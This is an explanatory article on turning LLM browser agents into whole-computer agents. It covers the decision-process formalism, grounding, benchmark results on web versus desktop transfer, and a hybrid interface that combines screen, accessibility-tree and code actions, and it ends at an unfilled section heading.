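# Extending LLM agents from the browser to the whole computer, with task-specific models

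## What is a browser agent, and what would extending it involve?

A browser agent is a language model that carries out tasks on the web by reading pages and acting on them in a loop. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until it finishes or gives up. A computer-use agent runs the same loop on a whole computer, using desktop programs, files and often the command line, where users type instructions to the operating system.

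A language model only turns input into output, so it needs surrounding software, called the harness, to press a button. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness. In a browser agent, the harness describes the current page to the model, executes the model's text output as a click or a keystroke, and records what has happened so far.

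### One small task, turn by turn

Suppose a user has moved house and asks an agent to change the delivery address at an online shop. The table follows this task in the notation of BrowserGym, a research environment for web agents described in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024). BrowserGym numbers every element on a page, and the model refers to elements by these numbers. The shop is fictional, and a real page would list hundreds of elements.

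| Turn | What the model receives (shortened) | What the model emits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: change the delivery address to 8 Station Road. Page "My account": `[88] link 'Orders'`, `[91] link 'Addresses'` | `click("91")` |
| 2 | Goal and earlier action. Page "Addresses": `[140] textbox 'Street', value '14 Mill Lane'`, `[152] button 'Save'` | `fill("140", "8 Station Road")` |
| 3 | The text box now holds the new street. A menu of suggested addresses has opened below it | `click("152")` |
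| 4 | The same page, plus an error message: another element covers 152 | `press("140", "Escape")` |
| 5 | The same page without the menu | `click("152")` |
| 6 | Page text: "Address saved", "8 Station Road" | `send_msg_to_user("Your delivery address is now 8 Station Road.")` |

The mistake on turn 3 is common. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show an agent that tries to press Google's search button while the auto-complete menu hides it. Their harness catches the resulting error and adds it to the next observation, so the loop continues and the model can try to correct itself.

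### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually write this loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone acting step by step in a world that they can see only in part. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, give the fullest version:

$$M = (S, A, O, T, Z, R, \gamma, H)$$

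- $S$ is the set of states. A state $s_t$ is everything that is true of the digital environment at step $t$, including what no screen displays: files, program memory, the network, the shop's customer database.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as a click, typed text or a scroll.
- $O$ is the set of observations. An observation $o_t$ is what the model actually receives, for instance one cell in the middle column of the table.
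- $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a_t$ turns state $s_t$ into state $s_{t+1}$. It is a probability because networks lag and pages load in an unpredictable order.
- $Z(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$ is the observation model, which links the hidden state to what the agent sees of it.
- $R(s_t, a_t)$, or $r_t$ for short, is the reward, in the usual setting 1 on completing the task and 0 at every other step.
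- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, and $H$ is the maximum number of steps.

The agent itself is the policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Training aims for the policy whose rewards add up to the most on average, with each later reward counting for less:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^H r_H\right]$$

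With $\gamma = 0.9$, success on the sixth action ($t = 5$) is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and success on the eleventh ($t = 10$) is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so shorter routes score higher.

The environment is partially observable, so the model can't see everything that affects the task. On turn 6 it sees "Address saved", but an order that the warehouse packed that morning may still carry the old address, and the page doesn't show this. The policy therefore depends on the history as well as the latest page. An empty form, for example, looks the same whether the agent has yet to fill it in or has just submitted it.

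Definitions differ mostly in how they set the reward. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, gives 1 at the last step for full success, a fraction for partial success, and credit for correctly declaring an impossible task impossible. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) includes the user's instruction in the definition and scores the entire sequence of states and actions against it. Scoring the whole sequence can penalise an agent for how it reached the right result, which a check on the final state may miss.

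### What the model sees and how it points

An agent can receive a web page in three forms. The DOM (document object model) is the structured tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. It is complete but very long. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues put the raw DOM of some pages at more than a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The accessibility tree is a shorter list of controls, with their names and states, that programs expose for screen readers and other assistive software. It can still exceed 100,000 tokens. A screenshot is an image of the page and shows what both trees leave out, such as colours, the contents of pictures, and overlapping elements.

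The form in which the model receives the interface affects how hard grounding is. Grounding means turning a description such as "the Save button" into an exact interface element or screen position. With a numbered tree, the model has to pick the element's number, such as 152, from a list. With a bare screenshot, it has to produce coordinates, as in `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`, and an error of a few pixels can make it click the neighbouring control or nothing at all. Set-of-marks prompting is a compromise in which the harness draws each element's outline and number on the screenshot, so the model can read the number from the picture.

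### How agents got here

The early work trained small networks by trial and error. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, released MiniWoB++, an enlarged version of an existing set of toy web pages. Each page was 160 by 210 pixels and had one task, such as ticking certain checkboxes or forwarding an email. Their agent could click an element or type a string copied from the instruction, and it received +1 or −1 at the end. Random clicking almost never earns the +1, so a network that learns only from reward has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore extracted loose recipes from human demonstrations ("click an email title, click Forward, type an address, click Send") and let the agent explore only actions that fitted a recipe. This method needed only three to ten demonstrations per task, whereas an earlier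 system had used about 200. However, it never succeeded on a twelve-step task that required acting on every matching tweet.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 a text-only browser for answering questions. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question and the visible part of the page, and replied with one of a few commands: search, follow a link, find text, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. The harness cleared the model's context after each command, so the summary was its only memory. GPT-3 did not know the command format, so the team fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of the task, in this case about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser. The best version also generated 64 answers per question and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored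 highest. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. WebGPT could only look things up and had no command for filling in a form.

Two years later, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, used a language model to solve much of MiniWoB++ without fine-tuning, giving it only two or three worked examples in the prompt. The model drafts a plan, lists the problems it finds, and rewrites the plan. For each step, it proposes an action, revises the action to match elements on the current page, and revises it again, up to three times, until the harness can execute it. On a shared set of 55 tasks, this beat the best earlier results from supervised learning by 37 percentage points and those from reinforcement learning by 27. Removing the last revision cut success on the simpler tasks by 60%, so much of the gain came from getting commands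 into a valid format.

It is less clear from that paper how far models can correct themselves. On its separate reasoning benchmarks, Kim and colleagues stopped the revisions as soon as the answer matched the correct one. They found that without this outside signal, the model tended to find fault with correct answers. The agent received only a page's HTML, and it did poorly on tasks such as counting shapes, where the answer depends on how the page looks.

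Models that read images removed that restriction. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a public beta. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model saw the screen only through screenshots, without a DOM or accessibility tree, and had separate tools for controlling the mouse and keyboard, running shell commands and editing files. The harness supplied all the earlier screenshots again at every step, whereas WebGPT started each step afresh. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) followed in January. It also worked from screenshots with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and was trained to ask the user before sensitive steps such as entering login details. It completed 38.1% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, but OpenAI first offered it to customers inside Operator, a product that only browsed the web.

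By late 2026, desktop control is an ordinary product feature. Anthropic released a research preview of it for Macs in March and for Windows in April. The preview takes over the screen only where Claude has no direct connection to a program, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). GitHub (2026) opened a public preview for its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows in October. In November, Google added desktop control to Gemini's Mac app (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*). The feature is for paying subscribers, according to *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026).

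### Two separate extensions

The first way to extend a browser agent is to give it a wider environment. The agent has to work outside the browser if, for example, the user's new address is in a tenancy agreement on the hard disk and a spreadsheet of subscriptions needs updating too. In the formal definition, the states now include the file system and every open program, the observations include the whole desktop, and the actions include anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. Xie and colleagues point out that the action sets of earlier web agents lacked even a right-click, or a Ctrl-click to select several items, which limited what those agents could learn.

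*HybridCUA* (2026) shows that the structure of the loop has to change very little. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, $I_t$, together with any text that the previous command printed, $\tilde{y}_{t-1}$, so its observation is $o_t = (I_t, \tilde{y}_{t-1})$. The text part is empty if the previous action wasn't a command. Nearly all its actions go through the shell, either as direct commands or as short Python scripts that move the mouse and press keys. The practical reason to extend an agent beyond the browser is that it can then use more programs. GitHub, for example, recommends computer use for old or purely graphical programs that have no programmatic interface.

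The second extension changes the policy and leaves the environment as it is. The general model, which plans, can pass one narrow task to a task-specific model, usually a much smaller one fine-tuned only for that task. In grounding, the standard example, the general model writes "the Save button in the address form", the small model takes that phrase and the screenshot and returns a pair of coordinates, and the harness clicks there. The shop's website receives the same click as it would without the small model. Hu, Liu and colleagues list a family of grounding models, including InfiGUI-G1, which comes in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters and handles desktop, phone and web screens. Van Duijn and colleagues describe another kind of task-specific model, OmniParser, which converts a screenshot into a structured description of its elements before the general model decides anything.

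Either extension works without the other. Anthropic's 2024 beta operated an entire Linux machine with a single general model, and a browser agent could call InfiGUI-G1 on every click without ever opening a desktop program. But builders have a reason to combine them. On a web page, the DOM identifies each element so the harness can number it, which makes grounding easy. If a desktop program exposes no such structure, the agent has only pixels to work from, and a model built just to find buttons is more useful.

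## Does skill in the browser carry over to the rest of the computer?

Skill in the browser partly carries over. Practice on websites makes models better at some desktop programs but barely changes their results in others. General working habits seem to carry over, but knowledge of a particular program mostly does not.

### What changes outside the browser

Suppose the user from the delivery-address example also wants the agent to copy the new address from a tenancy agreement on the hard disk into a letter, and to correct a spreadsheet of subscriptions.

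Desktop programs such as word processors and spreadsheets have no common equivalent of the DOM, and the accessibility trees they expose are often incomplete. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models whose harness has to treat the web and the desktop differently. On the web, the agent receives screenshots and information from the DOM, and it can click an element by its reference. On the desktop, it receives only screenshots and works with the mouse and keyboard.

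Researchers meet the same obstacle when they check an agent's work. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needed a separate checking program for each of 33 applications. A checker can read a browser's state through a debugging protocol and LibreOffice's through its programming interface, but it can read the state of other programs only through a settings database or the files they save.

Windows overlap, and typed text goes to whichever window has focus. If the agent clicks a spreadsheet cell to read it and then types the new street without first returning to the letter, it overwrites the cell. The same keys do different things in different programs. Ctrl+C copies text in a word processor but stops the running program in a terminal, and Enter submits many web forms but moves to the next cell in a spreadsheet.

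Desktop work also depends heavily on things that no screenshot shows. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, split the state of a desktop into five parts:

$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is what the screen displays, $h_t$ is hidden program state such as the focus, the clipboard and unsaved edits, $p_t$ is the files on disk, $r_t$ is whether each program is running or has frozen, and $c_t$ is the task's context. As on a web page, different states can look almost the same. A saved letter and an unsaved one may differ by only one character in the title bar. If the agent attaches the letter to an email before saving it, the recipient gets the version with the old address.

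Pillai and colleagues tested how well eight current models follow such changes. In one test, a model had to put three shuffled screenshots from a recording of office work in order. The best model did so correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The result shows that models misread desktops, but there was no matching test on web pages, so it is unclear whether they misread desktops more often than websites.

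The information for one job may also be spread across several programs. The street is in a PDF, the list of subscriptions in a spreadsheet and the account numbers in old emails, so the agent has to carry facts from one program to the next. This is hard inside the browser too. On WebArena-Verified, a benchmark that uses websites built to resemble real ones, the largest NorthCUA model completed 76.3% of single-site tasks but only 35.4% (17 of 48) of tasks involving several sites.

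Finally, a lost browser agent can usually type the site's address and start again from a page it knows. An agent that has selected the wrong tool in an image editor and left a dialog half finished has no similar way to start over. Undo reverses only some changes, and closing the program may discard the work. When the NorthCUA team collected training examples of long tasks, it saved a snapshot of the whole machine after each completed stage so a failed attempt could restart from there. An agent on someone's own laptop can't normally save and restore the machine this way.

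### One interface and three scores

The argument for transfer is that developers design graphical programs for a person with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. A model that has learned to read labels, open menus and fill in fields on websites therefore already has the mouse and keyboard actions it needs to use almost any other program, without a special connection to it.

In January 2025 OpenAI tested its Computer-Using Agent through that one interface on three benchmarks:

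| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps | 87.0% | not given |
| WebArena | Self-hosted shops, forums and similar sites | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs and files | 38.1% | 72.4% |

The last row doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the browser, because the tasks change along with the environment. The agent lost more points between WebVoyager and WebArena (28.9), which both run in the browser, than between WebArena and OSWorld (20). OpenAI describes most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple.

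The agent reached 74% of the human score on WebArena and 53% on OSWorld, so it fell further behind people on the desktop tasks. That could come from the desktop itself, a shortage of desktop examples in training, or the benchmark designers' choice of tasks. OSWorld also includes tasks in the Chrome browser, so its score doesn't measure desktop skill alone. A clean test would give one model the same job in both settings, such as a spreadsheet edit in a web-based program and in a desktop one, and score both the same way.

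Desktop scores have since overtaken web scores. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists 12 models with results on both OSWorld-Verified and WebArena-Verified, which are revised versions of the two benchmarks, and all 12 score higher on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Fable 5 gets 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 71.3% on WebArena-Verified, and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 83.2% and 69.7%. The test conditions differ between models, and the higher desktop scores probably reflect heavy training on the kinds of desktop task that OSWorld contains, rather than greater ability outside the browser.

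### From familiar desktop programs to unfamiliar ones

OpenComputer, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, helps test that suspicion. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs, creative software and development tools, whereas OSWorld covers about nine applications.

Software generated most of the benchmark. For each application, a coding agent wrote a checker that can query the program's state, and tested it against the running program. The pipeline then proposed realistic goals, dropped those that were too short or simple, and created the files that each remaining task needed. Tasks have 6.9 checks on average. The partial score is the share of a task's checks that pass, and the task counts as a success only if all of them pass.

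The checkers can be wrong too, so Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 easier tasks and compared each checker's verdict with a language model's. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checkers and repaired 68 of them automatically. On a separate sample of 120 tasks, the final checkers agreed with human judges on 113, while a language model judging from screenshots and the action record agreed on 95. Errors that matter can be tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

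| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, all checks passed | OpenComputer, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |

GPT-5.4 loses about seven points, while GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model specialised in graphical interfaces, loses nearly 90% of its score. Wei and colleagues conclude that the smaller open models generalise poorly between benchmarks. Both benchmarks test desktop work, so leaving the browser can't explain the drop. The drop suggests that a model can learn to use the handful of programs in OSWorld without learning to use a computer in general.

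Unfamiliar programs are probably only part of the explanation. The generated tasks may also be harder, and requiring every check to pass lowers a weak model's score more than a strong one's. EvoCUA-8B passes 38.1% of checks on average but fully completes only 10.9% of tasks. Even so, a small model's good OSWorld score is poor evidence that it will work well in programs outside that benchmark.

### Training on websites and testing on desktops

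The most direct test of transfer comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniteWeb*. They built a system that generates working websites together with tasks and automatic scoring. They then took UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an existing small model that operates screens, and gave it further reinforcement learning on 600 of these web tasks and nothing else. Its success on real websites, measured by the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, rose from 23.0% to 28.7%. On OSWorld-Verified, with at most 15 steps per task, it rose from 24.5% to 31.4%. The gains there were very uneven:

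| OSWorld-Verified tasks | Before web training | After |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 51.9% | 69.2% |
| Chrome | 22.9% | 36.9% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Operating system | 34.8% | 45.8% |
| Writer (documents) | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| Several programs at once | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| VS Code (code editing) | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| VLC (media player) | 34.2% | 35.3% |
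| Impress (slides) | 29.7% | 29.8% |

Some of the overall gain comes from Chrome, and that part isn't transfer beyond the browser. But image editing and email improved as much as Chrome did, while spreadsheets and slides barely changed. Scores for individual applications are noisy. Writer, for example, fell to 34.8% after the first 200 training tasks, then rose to 47.8%.

To find out what the model had learned, Zhang and colleagues looked at desktop tasks that it had failed in every run before the training and passed in every run afterwards. They describe three habits:

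- It keeps trying. Asked to switch VS Code to Arabic, the original model paged through the list of languages, didn't see Arabic and gave up after five steps. The trained model typed the name, scrolled, cleared the box and tried again until it found the option.
- It finishes the job. Asked to install Spotify, the original model searched for it in the software store and declared success. The trained model went on to press Install, enter the password and wait for the installation.
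- It stops when it is done. The original model attached a file to an email in four steps, then spent the other eleven opening and cancelling the file picker.

None of these habits depends on a particular program, which fits the pattern in the table. But the cases are selected examples, so they don't show how much of the gain the habits explain. A larger limitation is that UI-TARS-1.5-7B already solved about a quarter of the desktop tasks before training on the generated websites. The web training may have helped it use desktop knowledge it already had, and a model with no desktop training might gain much less.

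The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) found a similar effect in a much larger model. Reinforcement learning on mostly browser-based tasks raised the model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 83.7% to 88.2% and its score on OSWorld from 43.0% to 47.5%, a gain of 4.5 points on each. The model also gained 8.7 points on Android phone tasks. It, too, was already competent on desktops before the reinforcement learning.

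Skill in the browser doesn't automatically carry over to other devices, however. *UI-TARS* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same series, compared that model with Anthropic's computer-use model, which did well on web tasks but struggled on phones.

*WebWorld* (2026) describes a world model, which predicts what an interface will look like after an action but doesn't choose actions. WebWorld was trained on the web, then fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of desktop actions and their results. It scored 0.705 on predicting desktop changes, while a general model fine-tuned on the same examples scored 0.322. With 3,000 examples, the scores were 0.719 and 0.511. In this test, web training raised the score more than doubling the desktop data did, although its advantage shrank with more desktop examples.

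If each environment teaches something the other doesn't, the obvious step is to train on both, and developers disagree about how. The UI-TARS-2 team considered joint reinforcement learning across very different environments too unstable and expensive. It trained separate specialists from one starting model and then took a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta^{\text{merge}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \theta^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1, \quad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

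In this formula, $\theta^{(k)}$ stands for all the parameters of specialist $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is its weight in the merged model. In each field, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist. The NorthCUA team instead trained a single model on desktop and web tasks together, which the UI-TARS-2 team had avoided. Both approaches produced agents that work in both settings, but the two projects differ in starting model, data and date, so comparing their scores can't show which approach is better. Developers face the same choice when training agents for several operating systems, which is covered with the methods for training task-specific models.

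### What browser practice leaves out

Some desktop skills are rarely needed on the web, or at least in the tasks researchers use to represent it. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the interactions required by 15,700 tasks from four established web benchmarks. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, and none involved drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. By comparison, drags made up 11.1% of the actions in the office recordings that Pillai and colleagues used for their test of single actions. The gap is very wide, although the first figure is a share of labels and the second is a share of recorded actions.

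Pham-Dinh and colleagues then built 65 practice websites that include the missing interactions, and tested ten small open models on 369 tasks. The ten included models from Fara and MolmoWeb, two families built to work in a browser. The strongest of these browser models, Fara1.5-4B, completed 53.1% of the tasks, and MolmoWeb-8B completed 39.3%. Dragging was the weakest skill for every model, with an average success rate of 12.4%, and Fara-7B never succeeded at it. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but got the movement wrong. An agent usually plans the whole drag from one screenshot and sees the resulting value only after releasing the mouse button.

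There were only 17 dragging exercises, so small differences between the models mean little. A test on websites also can't measure how well Fara or MolmoWeb would do on a desktop, but it does show that they are weak at movements desktop work requires, such as selecting a range of cells or resizing a picture. Training on desktops doesn't guarantee these skills. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B, two models made for whole computers, succeeded at 0% and 12% of the drags, respectively. They also completed fewer of the web tasks overall than Fara1.5-4B or either MolmoWeb model.

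Other limits come from the agent's tools rather than from what the model has learned. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li et al., 2025) compared the tools of popular agents in mid-2025. Two well-known browser agents, BrowserGym's and Browser-use, couldn't run code or open files. Even a model that understands spreadsheets can't open one on the user's disk without a tool for doing so. Soni and colleagues addressed this by giving a single agent a browser, a command line, web search and a tool that converts PDFs, slides and other files into text.

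### What has to be learned program by program

Reading a written label seems to carry over well, because "Save" means much the same everywhere, but recognizing icons carries over less well. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* compares how often its models find text and icon targets of similar size (16 to 32 pixels) in professional desktop software. The smallest model found 84.6% of the text targets but only 53.1% of the icons. The largest found 94.6% of the text targets and 89.0% of the icons, so scale and training can close most of the gap. Part of that training used software manuals. In one virtual bass guitar, for example, small symbols stand for playing techniques, and a model can hardly guess from the symbol alone which button produces a "legato slide", so the team turned the manual's explanations into training examples.

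Commands can be just as arbitrary. In one recorded task, an agent had to make a chart with vertical columns in Calc. It set an option named `Vertical` to true and got horizontal bars, because the option has to be false for vertical columns. The agent found the mistake by looking at the chart, and the team added the correct setting to a page of instructions for later attempts. An agent doesn't always need retraining to use such details, since a harness can supply them as text.

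Experience on the web wouldn't have helped with that option, but neither would experience with most other desktop programs. The same problem occurs inside the browser. In OpenAI's trials of its 2025 agent on web apps, the agent added a shopping list to the to-do service Todoist in all ten attempts, but formatted a short text in an online HTML editor in only four out of ten. OpenAI attributed the failures partly to interfaces that the agent had rarely seen in training.

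## Should an agent act through the screen, the accessibility layer or code?

An agent that operates a whole computer should usually have all three. Code is the fastest way to change files, the accessibility layer suits the buttons and fields of an open program, and the screen covers what the other two can't reach. In most tests so far, agents did better with a combination of channels than with one, though the gain varies with the model and the tasks.

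### What each channel shows and where it fails

An agent that acts through the screen receives screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard input. This works in any program that a person can see and operate, but it requires grounding, and a screenshot leaves a lot out. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) notes that a screenshot can show the word "Send" but usually not whether it belongs to a working button. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet cell that displays a total of 1,240. The cell may contain that number or a formula such as `=SUM(B2:B6)`. Even a perfect vision model can't tell which from the screenshot, but a script can read the formula from the file. A screen agent can click the cell to reveal the formula, but it has to do this for every cell it checks.

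An agent that uses the accessibility layer receives the accessibility tree and can trigger a control's operations, such as "press", without knowing where the control is on the screen. The tree covers only what a program exposes, so canvases, media timelines and remote desktops often have no useful entries. The lower rows of a long list may also be missing until the program displays them. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, adds that a web page's tree may not match the page's current state.

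An agent that acts through code runs commands and scripts that change files, settings and databases, or that call a program's API. A script can read exact values and change thousands of them in one action. But some operations have no command, and code that edits files misses anything that exists only in a running program, such as unsaved changes. Code is also a poor way to judge appearance, such as whether the labels on a chart overlap.

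### Forty values and an open spreadsheet

Suppose the user's spreadsheet of subscriptions is open in LibreOffice Calc, with one unsaved change. The agent has to copy 40 new prices from a text file into cells C2 to C41. In the table, each click, key press, script or piece of typed text counts as one action.

| Channel | What the agent does | Actions | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Opens the text file and reads it, returns to the spreadsheet, clicks C2, types each price and presses Enter, then saves | 84 | It misreads a digit, or skips one price and puts every later one a row too high |
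| Accessibility | Opens the text file and reads its text from the tree, sets each of the 40 cells by name, then saves | 42 | The tree lacks the cells below the visible part of the sheet |
| Code | Runs one script that reads the text file and writes the prices into the spreadsheet file | 1 | Calc still holds the older copy, and the next save there erases the new prices |

A screen agent that copies and pastes needs only about eight actions, so a high action count can reflect a poor plan as well as a slow channel. Using code safely takes about four actions: saving the document, closing it, running the script and reopening the file. If the agent skips the other steps and only runs the script, the script still finishes without an error, but the user later loses the prices.

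Combining the three methods avoids most of these problems. The agent reads the text file with code, sets the cells in Calc through the accessibility tree, and takes one screenshot to check the result. Calc keeps the user's unsaved change, and the agent never has to read a price from an image.

### How Hybrid Computer Use combines the channels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, built an interface for this kind of mixture at Microsoft Research. Hybrid Computer Use (HCU) is an addition to existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can already run code. It gives them one tool for the accessibility layer and one for the screen, and the model decides which channel to use at each step. A typical exchange through the accessibility tool goes as follows:

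1. The agent asks for a view of a window. HCU collects the accessibility tree and shortens it by removing empty containers and merging repeated text. It keeps the full record, so the agent can search for controls that the short view omits.
2. Each control that the agent can use has a reference, such as `r74`. HCU ties the reference to the control itself before it shortens the view, so the reference doesn't depend on the control's label or its place in the list.
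3. The agent sends a batch of actions and wait steps. A wait step sends no input and holds the batch until something happens. One batch can click Export, wait for the export window, type a file name, press Enter and wait for the window to close.
4. HCU checks each target and carries out the actions in order. If an action fails or a wait runs out of time, it stops and reports how far it got.
5. HCU returns a list of changes: which checkbox is now ticked, which windows opened or closed, and what else differs in the tree. If it can't tell whether an action worked, it reports the effect as unknown.

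HCU's compact view can be far smaller than the tree it replaces. It described one window of the note-taking program Obsidian in 1,237 tokens, while the standard description in OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of long desktop tasks, took 30,526. Most of that saving came from a terser notation. Removing and merging elements cut the Obsidian view by only 12.6%, compared with 44.1% for a Chrome window.

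Batches and change reports also save time, by reducing how often the model has to respond. In an ordinary loop, the model has to respond after every action, and often has to ask for another look at the screen. HCU's current version accepts up to 64 steps in one call, so all 40 price entries and the final save could go in a single call if the tree lists all the cells. The version in the main tests accepted up to 32 steps.

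Mixing channels creates a problem of its own, because an action through one can make information from another out of date. For example, an accessibility action may open a dialog over the spot that the agent chose from an earlier screenshot, and the next click would then land on the dialog. HCU therefore has a guard that runs immediately before every action:

1. If the action names a control, the guard looks up the reference in the live program. It checks that this is still the same control and that the control can perform the action.
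2. If the action uses screen coordinates, the guard compares the desktop with the last screenshot. It checks the size of the desktop, the visible windows and their stacking order, the active window, and the window layout at the target point.
3. If everything matches, HCU sends the input.
4. If something differs, HCU sends no input for this action or any later one in the batch. It returns fresh evidence, such as a new screenshot, or asks the agent to look again.

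The guard never redirects an action to another control with a similar name. In one recorded session in the word processor Writer, it rejected a batch of clicks because the window layout had changed. The model chose new coordinates from a fresh screenshot, and HCU then sent all seven actions. But the coordinate check covers only windows, so it would probably miss a change in a page's layout if the window itself hadn't moved.

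Another recorded session shows why an agent may benefit from using both the accessibility layer and screenshots for one small job. In the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility tool, but the accessibility tree didn't show the new value. A screenshot confirmed that the word was there. The agent then pressed OK through the reference it already had, without needing to find the button in the screenshot.

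### What the combination gains

Wang and colleagues compared HCU with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also gives agents with code tools access to the accessibility layer and the screen. By default, CUA Driver returns a window's tree and a screenshot together. According to Cua, its developer, it tries to act in the background so that the user can keep working. It first addresses a control by name, then tries a pixel position or, for a web page, the DOM, and brings the window to the front only if those fail. CUA Driver reports an action as confirmed only when it can read the new state through the accessibility layer, because some programs display a change that they haven't applied.

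HCU puts finishing the task ahead of leaving the user's desktop undisturbed. In the tests, though, both interfaces were free to use the foreground. The table gives the results on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0:

| Model and interface | Partial score | Binary completion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with HCU | 72.37% | 32.40% | $10.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra with CUA Driver | 68.82% | 31.50% | $10.05 |
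| Claude Opus 5 with HCU | 72.06% | 35.19% | $22.67 |
| Claude Opus 5, official leaderboard | 68.31% | 31.43% | $28.43 |

The two GPT-6 Astra rows are the fairest comparison, because the model, harness and code tools are the same. HCU raised the partial score by 3.55 points, but the difference in binary completion is only about one task. HCU also made 30% fewer tool calls and cut the average time from 48 to 38 minutes, at the same cost. The two Claude Opus 5 rows differ in harness as well as interface, so HCU may not account for the whole gap.

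OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in an ordinary computer-use loop, slightly above the model's score with HCU. The figure comes from a subset of the tasks, so it doesn't refute HCU's advantage, but it makes the best models' remaining need for a special interface harder to judge.

Wang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran this test with the older model GPT-5.4 on 361 tasks from the original OSWorld, not OSWorld 2.0, and repeated it three times. Every version could still run code. A step is one response from the model.

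| Version | Score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full HCU | 65.59% | 28.60 |
| Without the screen tool | 66.08% | 32.16 |
| Without the accessibility tool | 62.79% | 33.28 |
| Without the written guide | 64.00% | 33.47 |
| CUA Driver | 62.30% | 40.74 |

Removing the accessibility tool lowers the score by 2.8 points, and the full version scored higher in all three runs. Removing the screen tool changes the score by no more than the variation between runs, but the agent takes 12% more steps. This doesn't prove that an agent can work without seeing the screen, because HCU's accessibility tool can also return screenshots and the original OSWorld may contain few tasks that need pixel control. Every version kept its code tools, so the test can't measure the value of code.

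The written guide explains when to use each channel and how to call the tools. Without it, the share of calls with badly formed arguments rose from 1.36% to 17.37%. The guide accounts for 1.6 of the 3.3 points by which HCU beats CUA Driver. Since CUA Driver offers the same channels, the rest of the lead probably comes from how HCU packages them, with waiting, checking and reporting in a single call.

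Models also use the same tools differently. GPT-5.4 made 80% of its HCU calls through the accessibility layer, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of them through the screen. Claude still scored 2.9 points higher with HCU than with CUA Driver. A harness that forced every model to try the accessibility layer first might therefore conflict with how some models tend to operate.

### Giving each channel its own agent

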